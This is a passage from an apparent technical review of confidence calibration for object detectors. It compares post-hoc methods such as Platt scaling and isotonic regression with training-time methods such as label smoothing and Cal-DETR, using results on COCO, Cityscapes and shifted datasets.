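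Studies of language models have reached similar conclusions about temperature scaling. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that temperature scaling could raise calibration error by up to 0.19, whereas Platt scaling and isotonic regression performed about equally well. It concludes that restricting the fit to a single parameter is usually unnecessary, since temperature scaling is just Platt scaling with no shift. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that isotonic regression often gave the largest improvements on mathematical questions, because it could correct curves that a single rescaling of the logits could not.

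### Calibrators that use the box's position and size

A calibrator that uses only the score applies the same correction to two pedestrians with the same score, even if one is at the edge of the image and the other is in the middle. Küppers and colleagues therefore extended existing methods to use four more inputs: the horizontal and vertical position of the box's centre, its width and its height, all relative to the image.

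The simplest box-dependent calibrator extends Platt scaling to sigmoid(w₁z + w₂x + w₃y + w₄w + w₅h + c), which has six parameters. Here z is the logit, and x, y, w and h describe the box. The calibrated logit is linear in position, so this calibrator can lower scores steadily from left to right but not towards both edges at once.

Beta calibration is more flexible. For inputs s_k between 0 and 1, it computes

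sigmoid(c + Σ_k (a_k log(s_k) − b_k log(1 − s_k)))

This reduces to Platt scaling when the score is the only input and a = b. With all five inputs, it has 11 parameters. For the horizontal position, making a positive and b negative lowers the score near both edges, which a linear function of position can't do.

Both formulas add up a separate contribution from each input. Küppers and colleagues also proposed versions in which the inputs interact, so the correction for a low score can differ at the edge of the image. The Platt version has 61 parameters and the beta version has 25, but the beta version captures only positive correlations between inputs. Their last method divides the scores, positions and sizes into bins and replaces each score with the precision in its bin. The number of bins multiplies with each added input, so this method needs far more data.

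Küppers and colleagues report that their calibrators outperformed score-only ones and gave reliable scores across positions and sizes. They tested only convolutional detectors (SSD, Faster R-CNN and R-FCN), so the benefit for large transformer detectors is uncertain. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) gives some reason to doubt it. It calibrated scores separately by box size to raise AP, which can work because the correction can reorder boxes. On a pair of two-stage detectors, AP hardly changed even with the best possible settings, and the benefit seemed to shrink as detectors became larger and more accurate.

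### Overfitted steps

Isotonic regression can produce scores of exactly 0 or 1. In the six-box example, the two highest-scoring boxes are both correct, so the top step has a value of 1. If the detector later gives a shadow on the road a score of 0.85, the calibrated score is 1. The log loss for that box is then infinite, and the software has no indication that the detection could be wrong.

*Beyond ECE* (2026) measured how often this happens with XGBoost, a classifier made of decision trees, on 15 datasets. By its measure of risk from confident errors, the raw scores were risky on 6 datasets, isotonic regression on 11 and Platt scaling on 3. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) found a similar trade-off in classifiers. Isotonic regression had a lower average calibration error than Platt scaling (3.2 points against 3.9) but a higher log loss (0.113 against 0.104). Both methods also increased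 the largest gap in any single bin, which is a noisy measure.

The problem at the top of the scale should be smaller with IoU targets, since even a correct box rarely has an IoU of 1. With 0/1 targets, developers can set the value of a step with k correct boxes out of n to (k + 1)/(n + 2) instead of k/n, which would lower the top step in the example from 1 to 0.75. They can also require a minimum number of boxes per step, or use Platt scaling for classes with few detections.

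### Tied scores

Isotonic regression gives every box on the same step the same score, so it discards their original order. This does little harm on the calibration images, because the algorithm merges boxes that were in the wrong order. On new images, however, the original order may be informative.

In experiments by Kuzucu and colleagues, isotonic regression with a separate calibrator per class lowered Deformable DETR's AP slightly, from 44.1 to 43.7 on COCO and from 37.3 to 36.6 on Cityscapes. Platt scaling left AP unchanged on both datasets, so tied scores are the likely cause. Software can avoid most of this loss by ranking boxes within a class by raw score and using the calibrated score as the probability.

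Separate calibrators per class can also change the ranking of detections from different classes. For example, a car with a raw score of 0.8 may end up below a bicycle with a raw score of 0.7. This can be an improvement, but it affects which boxes the software keeps if it keeps only a fixed number per image.

### A target that does not match the measure

The target used to fit a calibrator determines what the calibrated score means. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted calibrators for D-ECE and for LaECE and evaluated each on both measures. LaECE compares the score with precision times mean IoU. For LaECE, the target is the detection's IoU if it is a true positive and 0 if it is a false positive, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

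| Calibrator | COCO D-ECE | COCO LaECE | Cityscapes D-ECE | Cityscapes LaECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 12.1 | 3.5 | 20.0 |
| Platt, fitted for D-ECE | 2.4 | 15.8 | 2.3 | 19.8 |
| Platt, fitted for LaECE | 9.4 | 10.1 | 14.1 | 9.4 |
| Isotonic, fitted for D-ECE | 2.6 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 19.4 |
| Isotonic, fitted for LaECE | 9.3 | 8.2 | 14.2 | 9.4 |

Calibrating for the wrong target can make scores worse than leaving them uncalibrated. On Cityscapes, fitting for LaECE raised D-ECE from 3.5 to about 14, so the scores no longer matched the chance that a box is correct. A better fit could not solve this, because one score can't equal both precision and precision times IoU. If one part of a system uses the probability that a detected pedestrian is real and another uses how well the box fits, developers can fit two calibrators and output two scores.

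Even IoU may be a poor target for very small objects. If a box 60 pixels wide is 2 pixels too far to the left, its IoU is 0.94. For a box 6 pixels wide, the same error gives an IoU of 0.5. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which concerns people in infrared drone images, argues that IoU fails as a measure of correctness at this scale and replaces it with a distance that depends less on size. It accepts the finding that isotonic regression outperforms a recent training method on COCO, but points out that a post-hoc calibrator only rescales fixed predictions. If the calibrator is fitted to badly chosen targets, its scores will still match those targets.

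### An old threshold on new scores

A threshold chosen for raw scores has a different effect after calibration. Platt scaling changes the invented detector's scores from 0.45 and 0.85 to 0.65 and 0.75. Before calibration, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 both keep 60 boxes. Afterwards, the 0.8 threshold keeps none, while the 0.5 threshold keeps all 100, which adds 14 false positives.

Developers can keep the same boxes as before by putting the old threshold through the calibrator. With a = 0.25 and b = 0.67, a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.66 and one of 0.8 becomes 0.73, and both keep the original 60 boxes. Classes with separate calibrators also need separate converted thresholds. The conversion is less reliable for isotonic regression, because a threshold that used to separate two boxes may now fall on a step where their scores are equal. The new search in step 6 avoids this problem because it evaluates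 the boxes that the calibrated detector would output.

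## Label smoothing and other training-time methods

Platt scaling and isotonic regression correct a detector's scores after training, whereas training-time methods change the targets or the loss so that the scores ideally need no correction. The simplest is label smoothing, which lowers the training target for the correct class from 1 to, for example, 0.9.

### Softened targets

Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Bag of Freebies for Training Object Detection Neural Networks*, included label smoothing among several training changes meant to make detectors more accurate. For a softmax detector with K outputs, the target for output i becomes

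1 − ε if i is the correct class, and

ε / (K − 1) otherwise,

where ε is a small constant. Suppose a detector has four outputs (car, pedestrian, bicycle and background) and the box contains a car. The ordinary target is (1, 0, 0, 0). With ε = 0.1, it becomes (0.9, 0.033, 0.033, 0.033).

A softmax can't output exactly 1 with finite logits, so training on the ordinary one-hot target keeps pushing the car logit up. With the smoothed target, the loss is lowest when the car logit is about 3.3 above the others (log(0.9/0.033)), and any larger gap increases it. Some authors spread ε over all K outputs, including the correct one, which would make the target here (0.925, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025).

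A sigmoid detector has a separate yes-or-no target for each class, so label smoothing replaces each target of 1 with 1 − ε and each target of 0 with ε/(K − 1). With K = 80 classes and ε = 0.1, the targets are 0.9 and about 0.0013.

Smoothing lowers scores whether or not they are too high. If a box has a probability P of containing a car, the log loss is lowest on average when the score equals the average target, 0.9 × P + 0.0013 × (1 − P). A probability of 0.8 then gives a score of 0.72, and 0.5 gives 0.45. Smoothing therefore makes a perfectly fitted detector underconfident, but it can still help an overfitted one. If a detector gives scores near 1 to boxes of which only 80% are correct on new images, lowering those scores to 0.9 halves the gap between score and accuracy.

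### Results for classifiers

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, compared label smoothing with temperature scaling on three networks. A network that sorts small images into 100 classes had a calibration error of 15.0 points with ordinary targets. Label smoothing reduced it to 2.4, and temperature scaling, with a temperature of 1.9, reduced it to 2.1. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, the error fell from 7.1 to 3.5 with smoothing and to 2.2 with temperature scaling. For a network that translates English into German, it fell from 5.6 to 1.9 with smoothing and to 1.8 with temperature scaling. Temperature scaling was slightly better each time, although Müller and colleagues did not tune the amount of smoothing extensively on ImageNet.

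These results don't show whether smoothing makes it easier to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021), in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement*, explain why a lower calibration error can hide a loss here. If a classifier is overconfident in every bin, the signs of the gaps are all the same and the calibration error simplifies to

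mean confidence − accuracy.

If a classifier is overconfident in every confidence bin, with a mean confidence of 92% and an accuracy of 80%, its calibration error is 12 points. As long as it stays overconfident in every bin, any method that lowers its mean confidence reduces the error, even if the scores of right and wrong answers end up overlapping. This assumption is roughly true of ordinary classifiers, since Singh and colleagues found overconfidence in 80 to 95 of 100 bins on four datasets.

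They measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. They also tested focal loss, which limits confidence in a similar way. The table gives some of their results, with calibration error in points and AUROC in percent.

| Dataset and network | Error: ordinary | Error: smoothing | Error: focal loss | AUROC: ordinary | AUROC: smoothing | AUROC: focal loss |
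|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 90.9 | 76.0 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 93.8 | 73.5 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 92.1 | 73.6 | 91.7 |
| CUB-200, ResNet-50 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 87.0 | 86.1 | 85.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 86.8 | 85.1 | 85.2 |

On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, label smoothing reduced AUROC by 15 to 20 points and hardly improved calibration. On ImageNet the drop in AUROC was small, but label smoothing and focal loss both made calibration worse. The ImageNet network was only about 78% accurate on its training images, compared with over 99% on CIFAR-10, so it had overfitted less. Both methods presumably overcorrected, because the network was only slightly overconfident.

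### What a temperature can no longer repair

Temperature scaling never changes the order of sigmoid scores, so it can't restore separation that training has removed. Müller and colleagues give two reasons to think that label smoothing discards useful information.

"When Does Label Smoothing Help?" examines the last hidden layer and finds that smoothing pushes a network to keep all wrong classes equally far from the right one. Images of one class then form tight clusters, and the logits no longer show that one car looks a little like a van and another doesn't. Losing this information hurts when a small "student" network learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained without smoothing had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. Smoothing lowered the teacher's error rate to 0.59% but raised the student's to 0.91%.

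Müller and colleagues tested temperature scaling after label smoothing by varying the temperature of two translation networks, one trained with smoothing and one without. The smoothed network was already close to calibrated, so changing its temperature made its calibration worse. It also had a worse log-likelihood than the ordinary network at every temperature. Since log-likelihood depends on separation as well as calibration, the ordinary network with a fitted temperature was the better source of probabilities. But the smoothed network translated slightly better, so smoothing may still be worth using for accuracy alone.

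### Smoothing in detectors

The controlled test of label smoothing in *Probabilistic Approach for Road-Users Detection* (Melotti, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used a classifier rather than a detector. The researchers trained a network with ε = 0.2 to distinguish cars, cyclists and pedestrians, then tested it on sitting people, trees and poles. A score of about a third for each class would have been appropriate, but most of these objects still received a very high score for one class. A temperature of 1.82 on an otherwise similar network didn't solve the problem either. This is unsurprising, since the smoothed targets only covered objects of the three known classes.

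Melotti and colleagues also tested YOLOv4, a one-stage detector that uses label smoothing by default, on KITTI. In camera images, its false positives had an average score of 0.79, compared with 0.95 for its true positives. Label smoothing evidently didn't prevent high-scoring false positives, but these results don't show how YOLOv4 would have scored them without it.

The method closest to label smoothing in the main detector comparisons is margin-based label smoothing (MbLS). Ordinary smoothing pulls the gap between the correct logit and the others towards one value, whereas MbLS penalises only gaps that exceed a margin. Its developers designed it for classifiers, and Kuzucu and colleagues note that nobody had properly investigated how to extend it to detection.

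Penalizing large gaps between logits may work poorly for sigmoid detectors. In a softmax, these gaps determine the scores, so limiting them limits confidence. In a sigmoid detector, each score depends only on its own logit. If a box scores 0.88 for "car" and 0.01 for each of the other classes, the car logit is about 2 and the others are about −4.6. The gap is a large 6.6, but the car score is only moderate. A penalty on such gaps can lower a car score that was already too low.

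Zhang and colleagues also tried mixup, which blends two training images and keeps the labelled objects of both. It raised the accuracy of YOLOv3 on Pascal VOC from 81.5 to about 83.5. They noticed that the resulting detector gave lower confidence scores on average. Lower scores are not necessarily better calibrated, but one of the methods below is also based on mixing.

### Losses designed for detectors

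The main methods that add a calibration term to the detector's usual loss are TCD, BPC, MCCL and Cal-DETR. MDCA, another common baseline, comes from classification and compares the average confidence for each class with how often that class occurs.

*Cal-DETR* describes TCD as having two parts. One constrains the scores of all classes together, and the other penalises the difference between a box's confidence and its IoU. BPC ("Bridging Precision and Confidence") is designed to bring confidence in line with precision, and D-ECE measures the gap between the two.

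Pathiraja, Gunawardhana and Khan (2023), in *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection*, introduced MCCL. During training, the detector makes several predictions for each image with different parts of the network randomly switched off. The method then calculates the following for each image location that training has assigned to an object:

- s_k, the score for class k, from the average logits
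- c_k = 1 − tanh(variance of the logit for class k), the certainty about class k
- g = 1 − tanh(spread of the predicted box coordinates), the certainty about the box

The class term compares the average of (s_k + c_k)/2 over a batch of images with the share of locations whose true class is k. For example, if 40% of the locations contain pedestrians, and the average pedestrian score is 0.5 with an average certainty of 0.9, the two values are 0.7 and 0.4, a gap of 0.3. The box term is the average difference between g and the IoU of the averaged box.

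Pathiraja and colleagues report lower calibration errors than several baselines on Deformable DETR and on FCOS, a one-stage detector. But the class term can reach zero only if the certainties sum to 1 over the classes, because the scores s_k and the true shares each sum to 1. With 80 classes, the average certainty would have to be about 0.01. The term therefore rewards logits that vary a lot between predictions, although the ordinary detection loss works against this. It also compares batch averages, in which scores that are too high and too low can cancel, and it leaves out locations without an object, where many false positives occur.

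Cal-DETR has two components, logit modulation and logit mixing. A DETR decoder refines its predictions over several layers, and for each class logit, modulation calculates the variance u across these layers and multiplies the final logit by 1 − tanh(u). Suppose a car logit is 1, 2 and 3 in three successive layers. Its variance is 0.67, so the multiplier is 0.42. The final logit drops from 3 to 1.25 and the score from 0.95 to 0.78. If the logit had stayed near 3 in all layers, the score would hardly have changed.

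This amounts to a separate temperature for every box and class, 2.4 in the example. Unlike a shared temperature, it can reorder boxes with sigmoid scores. But it also leaves a logit of 0 unchanged, so dividing an uncertain logit of −3 by 2.4 raises it to −1.25 and its score from 0.05 to 0.22.

Mixing is closer to label smoothing. It averages the logits of all queries matched to objects in the image during training. It then replaces each of these queries' logits with 0.9 times its own logits plus 0.1 times the average, and softens the target accordingly. In an image with a car, a pedestrian and a bicycle, the car's target becomes 0.9 for "car" and 0.05 each for "pedestrian" and "bicycle". Training adds a loss on the mixed logits, with a weight of 0.5, to the usual loss.

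In tests on Deformable DETR, modulation alone reduced D-ECE on COCO from 12.8 to 11.0, mixing alone reduced it to 9.5, and both together reduced it to 8.4. On images held out from the Cityscapes training set, D-ECE varied with the amount of mixing, from about 8 when a query kept 0.8 or 0.9 of its own logits to over 10 when it kept 0.6 or 0.7.

### Results on COCO

Kuzucu and colleagues compared the published versions of these detectors, all based on Deformable DETR, on the COCO test half. The table gives D-ECE for boxes that score above 0.30 and for boxes that score above the operating thresholds chosen by LRP. Platt scaling uses held-out COCO images, with separate fits for D-ECE and LaECE0.

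| Method | D-ECE above 0.30 | D-ECE at LRP thresholds | LaECE0 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 15.0 | 12.7 | 44.1 |
| MbLS | 15.6 | 18.7 | 16.5 | 44.3 |
| MDCA | 12.2 | 14.3 | 13.1 | 43.8 |
| TCD | 12.4 | 14.4 | 13.0 | 44.0 |
| BPC | 9.8 | 11.4 | 12.4 | 43.6 |
| Cal-DETR | 8.7 | 9.7 | 11.6 | 44.4 |
| Platt scaling | 0.9 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 44.1 |

BPC and Cal-DETR clearly improve D-ECE, but Platt scaling, which fits two parameters, improves it far more. The differences in LaECE0 are smaller, and TCD and MDCA are slightly worse on it than the ordinary detector.

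MbLS makes calibration worse, probably because Deformable DETR was not already overconfident. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted its scores to precision, its LaECE was 15.8, because precision is higher than precision times IoU. If its raw scores had been 15 points above precision, LaECE would have been around 30. It was only 12.1, so most of the raw scores must have been too low. This agrees with the earlier calculation in which focal loss turns a probability of 0.8 into a score of 0.53. Focal loss already lowers the scores, so a method that lowers them further adds to the error.

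The original Cal-DETR experiments fit this explanation. The table gives D-ECE from *Cal-DETR* for three detectors on COCO and for Deformable DETR on Sim10k, a set of computer-generated street scenes where detectors are scored only on cars.

| Method | Deformable DETR | DINO | UP-DETR | Deformable DETR, Sim10k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 15.5 | 25.5 | 10.3 |
| Temperature scaling | 14.2 | 15.1 | 26.4 | 15.7 |
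| MbLS | 15.7 | 19.1 | 25.4 | 22.5 |
| MDCA | 12.2 | 16.3 | 26.5 | 10.0 |
| TCD | 11.8 | 15.6 | 25.2 | 8.6 |
| Cal-DETR | 8.4 | 11.7 | 23.9 | 6.2 |

MbLS increased the error for Deformable DETR and DINO and barely changed it for UP-DETR, which Kuzucu and colleagues found to be overconfident. Cal-DETR reduced the error for every detector, but lowered it by only 1.6 points, from 25.5, on UP-DETR, which is surprising for a method meant to curb overconfidence. On Deformable DETR, Cal-DETR must have improved D-ECE mainly by raising scores that were too low. Modulation may contribute, since it raises uncertain scores that are below 0.5.

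Temperature scaling looks poor in this table. The temperature for COCO was fitted on Objects365, but the one for Sim10k was fitted on leftover Sim10k images, and D-ECE on Sim10k still rose from 10.3 to 15.7. A change of dataset can't explain that rise. It could have happened because temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, or because the fit included low-scoring boxes. Beating this version of temperature scaling is therefore weak evidence that training-time methods are better than post-hoc ones in general.

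### Cityscapes and the training schedule

Cal-DETR's advantage on Cityscapes largely depended on undertrained detectors. When Kuzucu and colleagues trained both detectors for longer on larger images, Deformable DETR's D-ECE fell from 13.8 to 2.9, about twice the reduction Cal-DETR had achieved with the original schedule. Cal-DETR's D-ECE fell only from 8.4 to 4.0, leaving it worse calibrated than Deformable DETR. It was also less accurate, with an AP of 34.9 against 36.1.

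They repeated the wider comparison on their Cityscapes test half of 250 images, with all detectors trained on the longer schedule.

| Method | D-ECE above 0.30 | D-ECE at LRP thresholds | LaECE0 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 3.5 | 20.3 | 37.3 |
| TCD | 30.9 | 31.5 | 16.8 | 34.2 |
| BPC | 8.3 | 9.2 | 23.8 | 30.7 |
| Cal-DETR | 3.7 | 3.4 | 21.3 | 37.0 |
| Platt scaling | 2.8 | 2.3 | 9.6 | 37.3 |

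Cal-DETR and the ordinary detector are practically tied on D-ECE. BPC is worse on every column and loses 6.6 AP points.

TCD has by far the worst D-ECE but a better LaECE0 than the ordinary detector. Its scores must be much too low, because scores 31 points above precision would have an even larger error when compared with IoU. A loss that ties confidence to IoU could plausibly cause part of this 31-point gap, but not all of it if the loss worked as intended.

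The results may be partly unfair to TCD and BPC. Kuzucu and colleagues had to write their own version of TCD for Deformable DETR because no public one existed, and they lengthened training without changing each method's other settings. The right weight for a calibration loss may depend on the training schedule. That would also be a practical weakness, because finding a new weight means retraining the detector, whereas refitting Platt scaling takes little computation.

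### Do training-time methods avoid the need for held-out data?

Cal-DETR and MCCL both argue that post-hoc methods need a held-out set, which many projects don't have. Training-time methods need no separate calibration step, so projects with few labels can use every labelled image for training.

In practice, the advantage of training-time methods is smaller than it sounds because developers still need held-out images. *Cal-DETR* held out 20% of the Cityscapes training images to choose the amount of mixing and the weight of the extra loss. Developers also need held-out images to choose operating thresholds and, most importantly, to check whether the method has worked. Without them, a team that trained with TCD on Cityscapes might have deployed a detector whose scores were off by about 31 points.

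The other drawback of these methods is that they require retraining. Cal-DETR adds little computation to each training step, but a team still has to train the detector with it. Retraining a detector as large as EVA is a serious obstacle, and it is impossible to retrain a model if the team can only see its outputs, but post-hoc methods work in both cases.

### Corrections that rescaling cannot make

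Training-time methods can separate boxes that a score-only calibrator must give the same confidence, such as one around a clearly visible pedestrian and one around a shadow that both score 0.6. They can also improve the boxes themselves and find objects that the detector would have missed.

These gains are small on COCO. At an IoU threshold of zero, Cal-DETR has an LRP of 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for Deformable DETR, and its AP is 0.3 points higher. Platt scaling leaves both figures unchanged. MbLS also has a slightly better LRP, 56.8%, despite its poor calibration. For a team choosing a detector for accuracy, these gains may justify the training method even if the scores still need correction.

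Some of the information these methods use is also available after training. For example, developers could record how much a logit varies across decoder layers and give it to a calibrator alongside the score, much as Küppers and colleagues did with box position and size. Comparing Cal-DETR with such a calibrator would show whether Cal-DETR benefits from changing the training or just from using extra information.

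The same argument applies to very small objects, for which *Correctness Metric Matters* replaces IoU with another distance measure. A detector trained with a suitable measure doesn't have to learn to give low scores to useful boxes that are a pixel or two off. But a post-hoc calibrator can use the new measure too, so a fair comparison has to use the same measure for both methods.

### Labels from several annotators

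Label smoothing adds the same uncertainty to every object's label. If several people label each image, their disagreement can instead show which objects are ambiguous. Suppose eleven people judge the class of each box, as in the re-annotation by Penquitt and colleagues, and each class's soft target is its share of the votes. If all eleven choose "bicycle", the target for "bicycle" is 1. If six choose "bicycle" and five choose "motorcycle", the targets are 0.55 and 0.45. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 would give "bicycle" a target of 0.9 in both cases.

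Vote shares contain information that ordinary labels don't, so they are more likely to improve separation as well as calibration. They could also serve as targets for Platt scaling, but a clear bicycle and a doubtful one with the same score would still have equal scores after scaling.

Soft labels also change what a score means. A detector that learns the votes perfectly will give the doubtful bicycle a score of 0.55, which is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator would call it a bicycle. But if the test labels come from a majority vote, all such boxes count as correct bicycles, and the detector will look underconfident on them by 45 percentage points. The test therefore has to use the votes too, or a separate annotator's label for each image.

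*Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) proposes training a separate detector on each annotator's labels and combining the results. If one annotator habitually marks faint cells and another doesn't, the first detector might score a faint cell at 0.9 and the second at 0.3, for an average of 0.6. The method also captures disagreement about whether an object is there, which class votes on existing boxes miss. The compute required grows with the number of annotators, and the average will still be overconfident about any mistake that the detectors share.

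### Combining training-time and post-hoc calibration

A team can train a detector with a calibration loss and then fit a calibrator to its scores, but Kuzucu and colleagues did not test this combination. They fitted their calibrators to ordinary detectors and compared them with the uncorrected scores of Cal-DETR and the other training-time methods. *Cal-DETR* also reports temperature scaling only for ordinary detectors in its main results. Both sets of results show which approach is better on its own, but not whether Cal-DETR followed by Platt scaling beats Deformable DETR followed by Platt scaling.

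A lower raw calibration error gives little reason to expect a lower error after correction. In the comparison of 14 detectors, UP-DETR had more than twice DINO's raw error but was slightly better calibrated after isotonic regression. The same could happen with label smoothing. In the idealised calculation, smoothing makes every score about 0.9 times the true probability. Isotonic regression could undo this exactly, so smoothing would neither help nor hurt. A single temperature could not correct every score. For example, a temperature of 0.68 would restore 0.72 to 0.8 but lower 0.45 to 0.43, further from the true probability of 0.5.

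A useful test would be to train the same detector with and without the calibration loss, using a suitable schedule for each, and fit the same calibrators to both on the same held-out images. The comparison should include the Brier score, AP and LRP as well as the calibration error. If the two detectors differ only in their calibration error before the calibrators are applied, the loss has only saved a calibration step. If the loss has made correct and incorrect boxes harder to separate by confidence, as label smoothing did with predictions on CIFAR-10, the Brier score and AP should be worse even with the best calibrator.

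## Whether a fitted temperature transfers to new conditions

A post-hoc calibrator summarises how often boxes with each score were correct on one set of labelled images. If the detector is then used in fog, in another city or with another camera, those frequencies can change while the calibrator stays the same. The old correction may still improve calibration, or it may make calibration worse.

### Old calibrators in new conditions

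The hypothetical detector in the measurement section gives 40 boxes a score of 0.45 and 60 boxes a score of 0.85. The precision is 0.65 in the first group and 0.75 in the second. Temperature scaling, with a fitted temperature of 1.69, changes the scores to 0.47 and 0.74, while Platt scaling matches both precisions.

Suppose the detector runs in fog and outputs 100 boxes with the same scores as before, but the precisions fall to 0.45 and 0.55. The table gives D-ECE in points for this case and three others, without refitting either calibrator.

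| Conditions | Precision of the two groups | Raw scores | Old temperature | Old Platt fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.65 and 0.75 | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Slightly harder | 0.60 and 0.70 | 15 | 7 | 5 |
| Fog | 0.45 and 0.55 | 18 | 12 | 20 |
| Easier | 0.75 and 0.85 | 12 | 18 | 10 |

In fog, the raw score of 0.45 happens to be exactly right, but Platt scaling raises it to 0.65. Temperature scaling does better because it hardly changes the lower group's score and brings the upper group's score closer to its new precision. These numbers are invented, and the ranking of the methods depends on the shift. If both precisions fall by the same amount, Platt scaling does better than temperature scaling for falls of up to about 0.08, and better than the raw scores for falls of up to about 0.175. In easier conditions, temperature scaling is the worst of the three.

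In this example, refitting the temperature to about 8.1 cuts D-ECE in fog to 2 points, and refitting Platt scaling cuts it to zero. The Platt slope changes little, from 0.25 to 0.21, while the added term drops from 0.67 to −0.16.

### Why precision at a given score changes

Let π be the share of all boxes that are correct, and let f₁(s) and f₀(s) be the frequencies of score s among the correct and the wrong boxes. By Bayes' rule,

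logit of the precision at score s = log(π / (1 − π)) + log(f₁(s) / f₀(s))

If new conditions change π, the share of correct boxes, but not the score distributions of correct and incorrect boxes, the calibrated logit shifts by the same amount at every score. Platt scaling can make this correction by changing only b, but temperature scaling can't. The invented fog example is close to this case. Its share of correct boxes falls from 0.71 to 0.51, which would lower every calibrated logit by 0.86 and give precisions of 0.44 and 0.56 if the score distributions stayed the same.

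Real shifts usually change the second term too. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* separates changes in appearance (lighting, weather, sensor) from changes in class frequency and in context, such as the scale and layout of objects. It also lists differences in annotation, which can change calibration even if the detector's output stays the same. For example, if a new dataset's annotators draw tighter boxes, some detections that would have passed the IoU test with looser boxes will fail it.

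The same review explains why theory about classifiers under distribution shift applies only partly to detectors. The usual error bounds assume that the inputs don't depend on the model, but the last stage of a detector takes as input candidate boxes that earlier stages of the same network produce. Fog therefore changes which boxes the detector proposes as well as the scores it gives them.

### Corrupted images, fog and a different dataset

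Kuzucu and colleagues fitted class-wise calibrators for Deformable DETR on ordinary COCO and Cityscapes images, then applied them without refitting to shifted test sets. COCO-C and Cityscapes-C add artificial corruptions such as noise and blur to the usual test images, and Foggy Cityscapes adds simulated fog. Obj45K is the set of Objects365 photographs described in the section on held-out data. The table gives LaECE0, with the uncalibrated detector's LRP error in the last column.

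| Test images | Raw | Cal-DETR | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | LRP, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 12.7 | 11.6 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 57.3 |
| COCO-C | 14.6 | 13.8 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 71.5 |
| Obj45K | 16.4 | 18.8 | 17.0 | 17.2 | 72.0 |
| Cityscapes | 20.3 | 21.3 | 9.6 | 9.0 | 57.2 |
| Cityscapes-C | 21.4 | 23.0 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 80.2 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 18.5 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 10.0 | 69.4 |

Isotonic regression kept about three quarters of its benefit on COCO-C and in fog, but less than half on Cityscapes-C. On Obj45K it was slightly worse than no calibration. The reverse transfer, from Objects365 to COCO, also left the detector worse calibrated than before.

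Loss of accuracy doesn't predict which calibrators will fail. Deformable DETR has almost the same LRP on COCO-C and Obj45K, yet isotonic regression helped on COCO-C and not on Obj45K. It also helped on Cityscapes-C, where LRP was worst. This is possibly because LRP counts missed objects and calibration error doesn't. Corruption may mostly hide objects, leaving the boxes that still pass the threshold about as good as before. Obj45K has different scenes and different annotators, which could change the precision of those boxes more.

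The result on Obj45K depends on the measure. Isotonic regression improved LaACE0 from 35.8 to 33.3, but LaACE0 isn't strictly a calibration error, so LaECE0 is better evidence.

Training-time methods weren't more robust. Of the five that Kuzucu and colleagues tested on Obj45K, TCD did best, with an LaECE0 of 16.3, about the same as the ordinary detector, and Cal-DETR did worst. TCD had a lower LaECE0 than the ordinary detector in clear weather on Cityscapes (16.8 against 20.3) but a higher one in fog (24.4 against 18.5).

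This comparison leaves out temperature scaling. The papers that introduced TCD, BPC and Cal-DETR used it as a baseline, but with temperatures fitted on other datasets, as described in the section on held-out data. Such a baseline can't isolate the effect of fog or noise.

### Temperature scaling on corrupted driving data

*Query2Uncertainty* tests temperature scaling more directly, on two detectors that locate objects in three dimensions. One, PETR, uses six camera images. The other has the same transformer but takes its features from LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. Both were trained on nuScenes, a dataset of urban driving with ten object classes. The researchers fitted the calibrators on 40% of the validation images and tested them on the rest, then on artificially corrupted data at three levels of severity. They counted a detection as correct if its centre was close enough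 to the object's centre, instead of using IoU.

The table gives D-ECE, averaged over classes and over operating thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60.

| Calibrator | Camera, ordinary | Camera, corrupted | LiDAR, ordinary | LiDAR, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| One temperature | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
| One temperature per class | 5.3 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Platt scaling per class | 4.0 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
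| Isotonic regression per class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |

Under corruption, class-wise isotonic regression still cut the error from 13.0 to 7.4. The paper describes the post-hoc methods in this setting as close to the uncalibrated model, which is true of a single temperature on the camera detector but hardly of class-wise isotonic regression.

The calibrators removed about as many points of error on corrupted data as on ordinary data. Isotonic regression on the camera detector removed 5.6 points in both cases. Class-wise temperatures removed 3.2 points on ordinary data and 2.8 on corrupted data. The detectors' scores apparently have a distortion that persists in bad weather, and the old calibrators continue to correct it. They don't correct the extra error that the corruption adds.

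These averages combine very different results for different corruptions. With isotonic regression, the LiDAR detector had a D-ECE of 4.4 when the researchers removed some laser points and 8.6 when they removed whole laser beams, which roughly simulates a cheaper sensor. D-ECE was highest, at 11.0, under spatial misalignment. A displaced point cloud can look normal, so the detector's confidence scores presumably stay high while its boxes end up in the wrong place.

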